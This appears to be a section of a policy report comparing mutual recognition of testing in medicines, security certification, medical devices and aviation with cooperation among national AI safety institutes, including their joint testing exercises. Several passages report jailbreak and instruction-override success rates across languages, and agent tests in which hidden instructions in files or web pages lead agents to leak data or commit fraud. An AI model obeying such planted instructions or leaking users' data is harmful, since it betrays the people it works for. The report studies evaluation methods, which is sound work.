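The drug annex is the only failure that the two sides later repaired. It covers factory inspections, so the FDA, for example, can accept a European inspector's report on a plant in Europe without sending its own staff. The 1998 text defined two inspection systems as equivalent if they were "sufficiently comparable" for the reports to give adequate information, even if their procedures differed. An authority also had to show a pattern of consistent performance. Even then, the importing side would only "normally"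 endorse the reports. If a report looked inconsistent, or a defective medicine turned up, it could ask for another inspection and ultimately carry one out itself.

In 2012 a US law gave the FDA the authority to recognise foreign inspections wherever it found the foreign agency capable of meeting American requirements. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*, talks on a revised annex followed and ended in 2017. The Europeans had one agency to assess and approved the FDA that June. The FDA had 28 countries to assess. It began on 1 November 2017 with eight, as EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) records, and reached the last one, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. The assessments took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition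 Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. (The dates do not quite match. The Belgian regulator's announcement, FAMHP's *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections* (2019), describes the agreement as fully in force from that July day, but the FDA's own list dates its recognition of Estonia to November.)

The list in FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* also shows how narrow recognition can be. For human medicines, the FDA accepts Slovak inspections only of factories whose only product is a chemically synthesised ingredient for drugs taken by mouth. It does not accept Maltese inspections of plants that make sterile medicines. The agreement covers routine inspections and excludes human vaccines. When the two sides extended it to veterinary medicines in 2023, the FDA again reviewed the authorities country by country, and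 it recognised Romania's only in March 2025.

The second attempt probably succeeded because the FDA now had something to gain. It had clear legal authority, and every European factory it did not have to visit freed inspectors for other work. In 1998, recognition had mostly meant extra work for the FDA and savings for exporters. The design is a less likely explanation, because the 1998 text had already allowed the FDA to recognise authorities one at a time.

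### Software security: a ceiling on what members must accept

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product, a national agency issues a certificate, and the other members of a mutual recognition arrangement accept it. Each certificate carries an evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, which measures how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, not how secure it is. At higher levels, they study its design and code more closely.

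Members signed the first worldwide arrangement in May 2000 and replaced it in September 2014. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* lists two main kinds of product certificate that members have to accept under the current version. The first is based on a collaborative protection profile, which is a set of security requirements that members and industry wrote together for one type of product, such as disk encryption. The second can be based on other requirements, but members have to accept it only up to EAL 2. If a foreign laboratory has examined a product more deeply than that, other members need not recognize the extra work.

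The ceiling fits the lesson the Commission drew ten years earlier. Members readily accept each other's certificates when they have written the requirements together, but otherwise they promise to rely only on fairly shallow evaluations. Governments want deeper evaluations for their most sensitive systems, and they still decide for themselves whose to accept.

Countries can also join without testing anything themselves. Common Criteria's *News and Events* announced in August 2025 that Cyprus had become a "certificate consuming" participant, which accepts other members' certificates and issues none. Cyprus does no testing in return, but foreign vendors gain easier access to its market. This arrangement gives a small country expert evaluations cheaply but leaves it without testing capacity of its own to fall back on.

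### Switzerland, May 2021: recognition lapses overnight

For years the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's certificates for medical devices, until 26 May 2021. Neither side had invoked a suspension clause, but the recognition agreement still referred to directives that a new EU regulation on medical devices replaced that day. The Commission had refused to fully update the agreement until Switzerland concluded a much broader one on its access to the EU market, under negotiation since 2014.

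In March 2021 the European Commission had offered to keep existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree in time. The Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), which announced the end of recognition, is dated the day recognition lapsed and contains no complaint about Swiss testing. The Commission described the dispute as one about a "level playing field" in trade, which is the kind of political quarrel that The Future Society feared for AI institutes.

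Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative inside the EU and meet the EU's registration and labelling rules for outside firms. Swiss certifiers could no longer approve devices for the EU market, so manufacturers had to take new medium-risk and high-risk devices to a certifier in the EU. Existing Swiss certificates lost their validity at once, and firms that held them needed new ones even for unchanged devices. Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik's *MRA & CH* (2021), from a German industry cluster, complained that the change had hit the industry abruptly, with no transition period. A year later, on 26 May 2022, the same change took effect for diagnostic tests, such as those that laboratories run on blood samples.

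The Swiss government did not retaliate. A week before the deadline, it adopted fallback rules under which Switzerland kept accepting existing certificates from EU certifiers, and it gave EU manufacturers extra time to appoint a Swiss representative. Although recognition had formally been mutual, Switzerland probably had little choice, since refusing European devices would have hurt Swiss hospitals more than European firms.

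The 1998 EU–US agreement required either side to give six months' notice before leaving, and results from before the exit still counted unless a regulator objected, for example on safety grounds. Similar terms would have given Switzerland more protection against a formal exit, but they might not have helped. The EU changed its own rules and let its agreement with Switzerland fall out of date without formally leaving it. AI evaluation methods change much faster than medical device law, so a recognition agreement that names a particular test could lapse in the same way within months.

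The EU and Switzerland have been slow to restore mutual recognition of medical devices. In February 2026 the EU's governments decided to sign a new package of agreements with Switzerland, which may bring it back, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX: regulators check for themselves

Aviation authorities rely on one another more loosely. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies a new type of aircraft, and authorities elsewhere validate that certificate, normally doing much less work themselves. For Boeing, the home authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

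Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and cast doubt on the FAA's original approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019. The FAA cleared a modified version on 18 November 2020, but the Canadian and European authorities made their own decisions. Transport Canada's *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements* (2021) dates the Canadian directive to 18 January 2021. EASA gave its approval on 27 January.

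Both had already been doing their own reviews. Transport Canada (2020) began its validation in October 2019, in parallel with the FAA's work, and flew Boeing's test aircraft in August 2020. It spent well over 15,000 hours on the review. EASA (2020) assigned about 20 experts for about 20 months, or up to 33 person-years of work. Global Times quoted its director, Patrick Ky, as saying, "We performed our own checks and flight tests."

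All three authorities concluded that the modified aircraft was safe, but the Canadians and Europeans added their own conditions. According to AIN's *Transport Canada Validates 737 Max Changes* (2020), both planned to let crews stop the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn pilots of a stall. The FAA's order did not provide for this. A false warning that will not stop can distract pilots when they need to think. Canada also required extra training.

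These reviews did not change the verdict, and airlines outside the United States waited about two months longer. But the reviews had already influenced the American decision. Transport Canada reported that it had helped shape many of the FAA's requirements. This influence also weakens the claim that the reviews were independent. Ky maintained that EASA had worked "in full independence" of Boeing and the FAA, and a Canadian official gave the House of Commons of Canada a similar assurance. The authorities may well have made their decisions independently, but they examined the same modifications and talked to each other throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would have been. Agreement between two AI institutes would be weaker evidence for the same reason if they compared notes while testing the same model.

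These authorities could stop relying on the FAA because they had kept the legal right to decide for themselves and employed enough engineers and test pilots to do so. A country without such staff would have had to choose which foreign authority to believe. In Europe, individual member states also had the right to decide. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that some EASA member states had still not lifted their own bans when EASA approved the aircraft. The regulators' caution mostly took up staff time, whereas in the Swiss case firms paid.

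### Rivals and secrets

Recognition of foreign test results has spread beyond close allies, but hardly to strategic rivals. The OECD's chemicals system is the best test of this pattern because any country can apply to join. The OECD has courted six countries with growing chemical industries. Brazil, India and South Africa are now full adherents, but Russia, Indonesia and China are not. Indonesia's absence suggests that rivalry is not the only explanation. Joining requires a government to build an inspectorate and open it to foreign evaluators, which is expensive for any government and may be especially unwelcome to one that distrusts the evaluators.

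Cooperation goes somewhat further in aviation. Chinese airlines were flying the 737 MAX before the crashes, so China had let into service an aircraft that American officials had certified first. But after confidence in the FAA collapsed, China was the slowest major authority to clear the aircraft again. It still had not done so in late January 2021, by which time the American, Brazilian, Canadian and European authorities all had.

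Even the closest partners don't accept each other's rules for some of the most dangerous goods. Australia and New Zealand let almost anything that can legally be sold in one country be sold in the other, but in 2010 they made their exemptions for medicines, hazardous substances and industrial chemicals permanent.

The 1999 European agreement on security certificates, SOG-IS, states that a member need not recognise a foreign certificate for a product it is considering using to protect classified information. This exception covers only that use, so a government could accept a French certificate for a hospital firewall but insist on its own evaluation before installing the same firewall in its defence ministry. Governments could treat AI models the same way, relying on a foreign evaluation of a model for public use but repeating the tests before giving that model access to classified information.

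## From 2023: Institutes publish their test methods and exchange staff

Drug and aircraft regulators already had standards, laboratories and inspectors when they began to accept one another's results. Governments had almost none of this for AI in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Their first plans there included sharing test methods (level 1) and lending each other staff, which comes close to observer exchange (level 2).

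### Two agreements at Bletchley

The summit produced two texts, and China joined only one, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK Government's text of the declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing. Governments would develop policies suited to each country, "tools for safety testing" and more public expertise, and would collaborate "as appropriate". In the declaration, no government committed to testing a model or sharing the results.

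A smaller group met on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China and its developers were absent. This group's plans were more definite. Models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after release, and governments would share the results, if they safely could, with other countries where the model was going into use. Governments would also work towards shared methods and "explore arrangements for skills exchange and secondments" (temporary loans of staff).

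The statement limited cooperation on testing to governments "with aligned interests", which probably explains who attended which meetings. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) note in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the British hosts invited Chinese officials to some of the summit's meetings but not all. China could join the discussions of the risks, but the testing plans were limited to a smaller group of governments and to American and European companies.

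The same division appeared at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where China attended but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) calls the reason unclear but suggests China may have seen the process as too Western. But one Chinese developer, Zhipu, joined 15 other companies in promising to publish how they would measure risk and what level they would consider intolerable.

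### The institutes and their Network

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces it back to the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute is not a regulator. It had two dozen researchers by February 2024, became the AI Security Institute (AISI) a year later, and had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

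The United States announced its own institute, now called CAISI, at about the same time and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on measurement. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

The UK and US AI safety institutes set out their plans to cooperate in a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK Government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods and infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They intended only to "explore personnel exchanges", though the UK institute (AISI) later described the memorandum in stronger terms, as an agreement to "enable expert talent transfers".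 The institutes would share information only as national laws and contracts allowed. If those contracts include the ones with AI developers, a developer can limit what the two governments share with each other.

Raimondo launched the Network in Seoul the following month. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the ten initial members, and the membership has not changed since. Nine of them had been in the smaller testing group at Bletchley, and Kenya was new. Germany and Italy, which had also been in the Bletchley group, now took part only through the EU. China still did not take part.

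The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding statement listed things the members "may" do together, such as exchanging evaluations, but set no specific goals. Adan and colleagues thought the Network was better described as a gathering than as an organisation. It had no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions, and British and American officials did the secretarial work.

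### Inspect: what another country can rebuild

AISI at first kept the details of its test methods confidential. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) explains that this was to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the tests. AISI did publish some results, including a rise in language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A foreign institute could learn the subject and the scores, but could not rerun the test.

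In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. The UK Government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presents it as the first testing platform from a state-backed body to be released for wider use. The tester chooses a model, a set of tasks and a scoring rule. Inspect gives the model the tasks, lets it take many steps and use tools if necessary, scores the answers and keeps a log. Anyone may use it for free under an open-source licence.

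A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure that supports the tests. It explains how to isolate a dangerous program, control access to companies' models, give researchers a place to work, and run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. AISI encourages other organisations to use it as a blueprint for "building their own AISI".

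Even with all of this, a new institute would have to supply a good deal itself.

| Part of an evaluation | What it can take from AISI | What it must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | More than 200 public tests | Confidential tests of dangerous abilities, and the analysis of threats behind them |
| Elicitation | Software for prompts, tools and multi-step work | The most sensitive techniques for getting past safeguards |
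| Scoring | Scoring code and logs | Specialists to write marking guides and check the AI grader |
| Infrastructure | Designs and some of the code | Computers, money and security staff |
| The model | Software that connects to models it can already reach | Versions without safeguards, which only the developer can provide |

The missing parts matter because AISI does not rely on automated tests alone. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three stages of testing. Automated tests take a few days and show where to look. If they find something worrying, staff spend one or two weeks on tailored elicitation and new attacks. The most serious cases can take several weeks. Specialists probe the model by hand, and AISI sometimes runs an experiment comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who use an ordinary internet search.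 AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from the automated stage alone, which is the stage Inspect makes easiest to copy. A country that downloads Inspect can screen models, but it will need its own specialists to judge how dangerous they are.

AISI hides part of its method from the developers too. It wants guarantees that they will not log its queries, since they could otherwise train on its questions.

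Releasing Inspect has also benefited Britain. More than 240 people have contributed to the code. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial, METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted it. As more testers use British software, their methods will become more like British ones, and ministers openly wanted that kind of leadership.

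### What belongs in a published report

Other countries need a report to learn how a tester actually ran a test, since the software shows only how it could be run. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts. A good report explains which threat the test concerns and what score would be alarming or reassuring. It gives a sample question with the model's response, describes the grading and elicitation, and compares the model with human experts or explains why it doesn't. It also notes any notable disagreement over what the results mean.

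That last group of items goes beyond the Network's 2026 guidance, which does not cover interpretation. They may be the most useful items for a foreign reader because they show, from before the testing country saw the score, which results it would consider bad.

Company reports often omit much simpler details. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a public biology test, with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. That probably made it a better test, but outsiders can't follow the change unless the company documents it well. McCaslin and colleagues also concede that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, since the tester may have used a private version of the model or private questions.

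### What Chinese institutions have published

Chinese institutions have published tools and research outside the Network. Adan and colleagues described several in November 2024. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab developed OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that checks, among other things, whether a model will help users with cyber, chemical or biological weapons. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, evaluates models on a platform called Fangsheng and has published research on the risks of large models.

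Bucknall and colleagues mention that CAICT has also released voluntary safety commitments, which several leading Chinese developers signed. These are closer to the company promises from Seoul than to a test method. SALAD-Bench is the better comparison with Inspect Evals. It shows that Chinese researchers test for some of the same dangers as AISI does, but not how a Chinese government body would test a model before release or what result would worry it.

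### Can a published test help someone build the weapon?

A thorough test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon lists what an attacker would need to know. The marking guide may be more dangerous than the questions, because it sets out what a correct answer must include. Charnock and colleagues warn that full test records could name specific pathogens or reveal weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Even a report without instructions can draw attention to a promising way to make a weapon.

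The usual reply is that testers can choose how much detail to publish. One example is *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give away dangerous biomedical information. Its creators planned to release the scoring scale, the analysis code, overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of all 24 scenarios. The public version replaces sensitive names, quantities and procedures with placeholders, so readers can see how the test works without seeing the dangerous content. Access to the original material is restricted.

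Another approach is to sort whole tests by danger. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model from Meta, uses three groups of biology tests. Anyone can obtain the first group, but Meta keeps the other two private. The second group tests knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the third deals directly with harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them.

Adan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments. They see very little risk in sharing test software or the list of dangers each institute tests for. Institutes might reasonably withhold their best elicitation techniques, and share methods for national security tests only with countries their governments already exchange intelligence with. Bucknall and colleagues likewise think that sharing general frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer)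 probably doesn't expose anything sensitive.

For software of this kind, the reply seems convincing. It is weaker for the most dangerous subjects, because a foreign expert cannot check the details that the tester removes. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company should give the missing details to an independent third party, such as a testing institute, and include the third party's statement in the report. This could work well within one country. But if AISI publishes the report and the reader is in Beijing, a statement from CAISI will hardly help, and there is no obvious neutral body with the expertise and clearances to replace it.

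Placeholders also protect only against readers who cannot fill them in, and AI may be making them easier to fill in. In October 2026 AISI published an experiment on whether coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited published information. AISI wanted to know what this would mean for controls on access to such tools. Institutes face the same problem when they decide what to leave out of a test description, and they have to allow for future models as well as current ones.

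### Meetings and staff exchanges

Institutes have published their test methods, but there is little evidence that they exchange observers. The Network's specialists have met several times since San Francisco, most recently in Seoul in 2026, to discuss good practice. AISI opened an office in San Francisco, close to the American developers. In May 2026 it agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work on evaluation practice, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. These contacts let experts compare notes, but that falls short of observing each other's tests. British and American staff have come closest to doing so in their joint tests.

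The formal texts add little about observers. Both the Bletchley statement and the UK–US memorandum use the word "explore". Secondment also differs from observation, because a seconded engineer works for the host, perhaps for months, and may run tests. Neither text specifies how many people may come, how much notice they need or what the host may keep from them. In 1986, countries that trusted each other far less settled all three points for military exercises in the Stockholm Document.

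AISI's internal rules would make it difficult to host even a visitor from a friendly institute. It splits its staff into groups with different access, keeps a list of names for each, and tells people only what they need to know. Every major AI company and every test of an unreleased model has a code name. AISI already withholds many of these details from its own employees, so it would have to make an exception for a foreign guest. The developer might also object. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to offer their models voluntarily if they expect the results to be shared more widely.

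### Proposals to admit Chinese observers

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three classes of membership for the Network. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associate members, normally countries new to AI safety, would join working groups and receive selected material. Observers could be companies, universities or individuals, and would contribute expertise to particular projects.

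China could then become an associate member, which would let it join some discussions without a vote. If the United States would not accept that, the Network could admit individual Chinese institutions as observers. The paper suggested the Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and a governance institute at Tsinghua University, and named scientists such as Andrew Yao. It noted that CAICT has closer ties to the government than the others. That makes CAICT riskier to admit, but possibly more useful if the aim is to reach Chinese officials.

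They thought short, fixed-term projects would suit such members best. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and the Network would know better whom to invite next time. There was some official interest at the time, since Raimondo had hinted that Chinese scientists might come to San Francisco.

An observer member would sit in a working group, but nothing in the proposal would let them watch AISI or CAISI test a model, so the name is slightly misleading. The proposal would be a step towards level 2 at most. American and Chinese researchers already write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, including papers on AI safety, so the proposal would add little scientific contact. It would mainly give that contact official standing, which is why Washington might refuse.

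### Levels 1 and 2 under the four questions

Publishing test methods requires very little trust between governments. Even a government that distrusts the UK can read the code of Inspect, search it for hidden functions and run it on its own machines. Publishing doesn't require reciprocity either, since the UK's AISI released Inspect without asking other governments for anything in return. A foreign institute can run a published test on an open-weight model and compare its score with the published one, but it cannot confirm that AISI uses equally good methods in its confidential work.

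AISI could stop updating Inspect, but it could not withdraw the copies already in use, which protects the tool's users. A country that has built its testing on Inspect would still have working software after a dispute with the UK, whereas Swiss manufacturers' certificates became worthless overnight in 2021.

Exchanging observers requires more trust from both sides, because the host relies on the visitors to be discreet and the visitors rely on the host to show them a normal test. Reciprocity is likely to matter, especially between rivals, but equal numbers of visits would not be an equal exchange if one side's methods were much better. An observer can confirm how many attempts a model had and how many succeeded, but cannot tell from watching whether the developer will release the same version or whether the host has a more revealing test that it does not show visitors.

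A host worried about secrets could begin with tests from a public collection such as Inspect Evals. Visitors would see how competently the institute works but learn little about its confidential methods. More sensitive tests carry a lasting risk, because an engineer who has seen which prompts get past a model's safeguards will still know them even if the host cancels later visits.

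## From 2024: Several countries test the same AI models

In a parallel test (level 3), each country tests the same model itself, and the testers then compare results. Observers, by contrast, see only the tests the host chooses to run. Governments began running parallel tests on AI models in autumn 2024. In most of the early exercises, they were more interested in why their scores differed than in the models themselves.

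### Pre-release tests of Claude and o1

The British and American institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. They published results on 19 November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) lists the subjects as biology, hacking, software development and safety. The two institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, according to UK AISI.

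The institutes described their work on Claude as "separate but complementary tests". Such tests cover more ground, but one institute's results can be checked against the other's only where the tests overlap. In biology, the institutes published only the American results, so outsiders could not compare the two countries' findings on what may have been the most sensitive subject. The institutes were more open about some of their methods. The technical report by US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) has an appendix with the instructions that the Americans gave to the AI model that graded their safeguard tests.

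### November 2024: three institutes, one maths test

The Network's members wanted to know whether the same test would give each of them the same result. They held three joint exercises, and South Korea and Singapore later ran one of their own.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Material | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public tests | Automatic |
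| February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | An AI grader and humans |
| July 2025: data leaks and fraud | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Two AI graders and humans |
| July 2025: hacking | United Kingdom, EU, Australia | Two, unnamed | 119 tasks | Automatic |
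| January 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three, unnamed | 11 scenarios | An AI grader; humans checked 10% |

The three institutes wanted to study the testing process, so for the pilot they chose an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and tests that had become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Their experts met weekly to study the process. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes what went wrong.

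One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and to the software that extracts the final answer from its text. A model that runs out of space, or phrases its answer in an unexpected way, gets no credit for a problem it has solved. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's remained slightly lower, perhaps because Britain had used different worked examples from the other two.

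The scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed for another reason. Its F1 score combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall *R* (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The United States reported a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. The differences came from how each country prompted the model, not from mistakes. The United Kingdom gave it basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore added four examples. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what the model can do for someone who writes prompts carefully.

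The Network addressed this problem in its 2026 guidance. Testers should always mark answers in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts depends on their purpose. If they want to find a model's maximum ability, identical prompts may be unfair to a model that responds badly to them. Two institutes looking for dangerous abilities may therefore have good reason to use different prompts, but this makes any difference in their scores harder to explain.

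The Americans also ran a third test, in fourteen languages, for which the Network needed native speakers. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have made the gap look larger than it was.

### February 2025: ten languages and five kinds of harm

Nine members took part in the next exercise: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

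Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups, and most other participants contributed translations and human judgement. This was therefore closer to a joint project than a strictly parallel test.

Human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models' safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks. The Japanese team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

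The AI grader disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or fewer in four other languages. The disagreements most often arose when the model gave a warning followed by the harmful help, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, the grader passed an answer that the human marker did not. A user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test, and the model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer.

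An overall disagreement rate can make such a grader look more accurate than it is. The Japanese team published a breakdown of 400 answers from each of two models. For one model, the human markers found 81 answers unacceptable, and the grader caught only 41 of them. It agreed with the humans in 90% of cases because most answers were acceptable and it marked all of those correctly. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers. A tester relying on this grader would have reported about half as many unacceptable answers as the humans found, or fewer.

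Human markers disagreed with each other too. The French and English markers read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French marker thought they were detailed enough to help an offender. When a model accidentally repeated a password it was supposed to keep secret, the Chinese marker sometimes counted that as a successful attack and the English marker did not. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers. But the markers could see the AI grader's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them. For its next exercise, the Network moved those verdicts out of the main marking sheet, though markers could still consult them.

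Translation sometimes changed the test. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a much more innocent-sounding request to copy it. A Canadian marker pointed out that one prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, makes the same point about more serious dangers, noting that an answer may be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, depending on local laws, institutions and likely attackers. Two governments can work together to fix a technical problem such as a token limit, but they may rate the same answer differently and both be right.

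### July 2025: agents that leak data, commit fraud and hack

The same nine members then tested agents, models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. They published the results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led the work on hacking. The fullest account is *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026).

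In some tests of leaks and fraud, the user asked for something plainly criminal. In others, the user set a harmless task, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group of tasks was harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. An agent passed if it refused the criminal request, ignored the hidden instruction, or did the vague or risky task safely. The larger of the two models passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%.

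AI graders did worse here than with simple answers. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with human markers of about 23% for one grader and 28% for the other. In one task, the graders treated a user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. Some agents began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question. Human markers failed them for starting, but some graders passed them because they had not finished. The graders were more lenient than humans in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

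The Canadian team found that the results could be misleading even with perfect graders. The smaller model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English, so it seemed safer in Farsi. But agents working in Farsi also failed to operate their tools much more often, and they frequently began harmful tasks that they could not complete. The team concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved. The French team objected to combining the results into a single pass rate, because a "pass" meant refusing in one kind of task and helping in another.

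The UK, the EU and Australia tested hacking with 119 exercises from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. In each exercise, the agent has to break through some protection to find a hidden string of text. The three institutes first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per exercise and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then varied some of the settings.

Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, and removing one of the agents' programming tools had only a small effect because the agents found workarounds. The choice of exercises mattered far more. In one set of runs, a model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on the harder Cybench. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made one of the two models perform worse. Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about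 which one, but their detailed results suggest it was Model E. Its scores on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and the highest setting.

Advice of this kind quickly becomes outdated. In 2025, the members could reasonably conclude that extra tokens were wasted on the models they had. Less than a year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, forty times the baseline.

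### 2026: South Korea and Singapore get different numbers

South Korea and Singapore came closest to a strict parallel test. They agreed on 11 office and customer-service scenarios, such as handling a refund or setting up a new employee's accounts, and each built its own test environment. Each country ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives both sets of results.

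| Measure (Singapore / South Korea) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs fully correct and fully safe | 39.4% / 8.2% | 13.6% / 2.9% | 2.1% / 0% |
| Runs fully safe | 56.9% / 34.5% | 35.5% / 13.5% | 14.4% / 2.9% |
| Single safety conditions met | 84.1% / 79.4% | 69.5% / 59.5% | 63.5% / 59.6% |
| Safety conditions that never applied | 4.5% / 16.4% | 12.1% / 18.3% | 26.0% / 82.0% |

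Both countries ranked the models in the same order on the first two measures, but the scores were far apart. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in the test set-up and in the software that connected each model to its tools.

Part of the gap comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which turns a modest difference between two test environments into a large difference in the headline result. Each task had between 5 and 15 conditions, and a run counted as fully correct or fully safe only if it met all the relevant ones. If an agent meets each of ten conditions independently with probability 0.85, it meets all ten about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). If the probability is 0.75, it meets all ten about 6% of the time.

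Model C's safety results can also mislead. It appears to have met about 60% of its safety conditions in both countries. But in South Korea it failed so early in most tasks that 82% of those conditions never applied. A condition against leaking a secret in an email, for example, doesn't apply if the agent never sends the email.

Agreement on the ranking may be enough for a company choosing between the models, but it may not be enough for a regulator. If the law required an agent to be fully safe in at least half of its runs, Model A would be legal on Singapore's figures and illegal on South Korea's.

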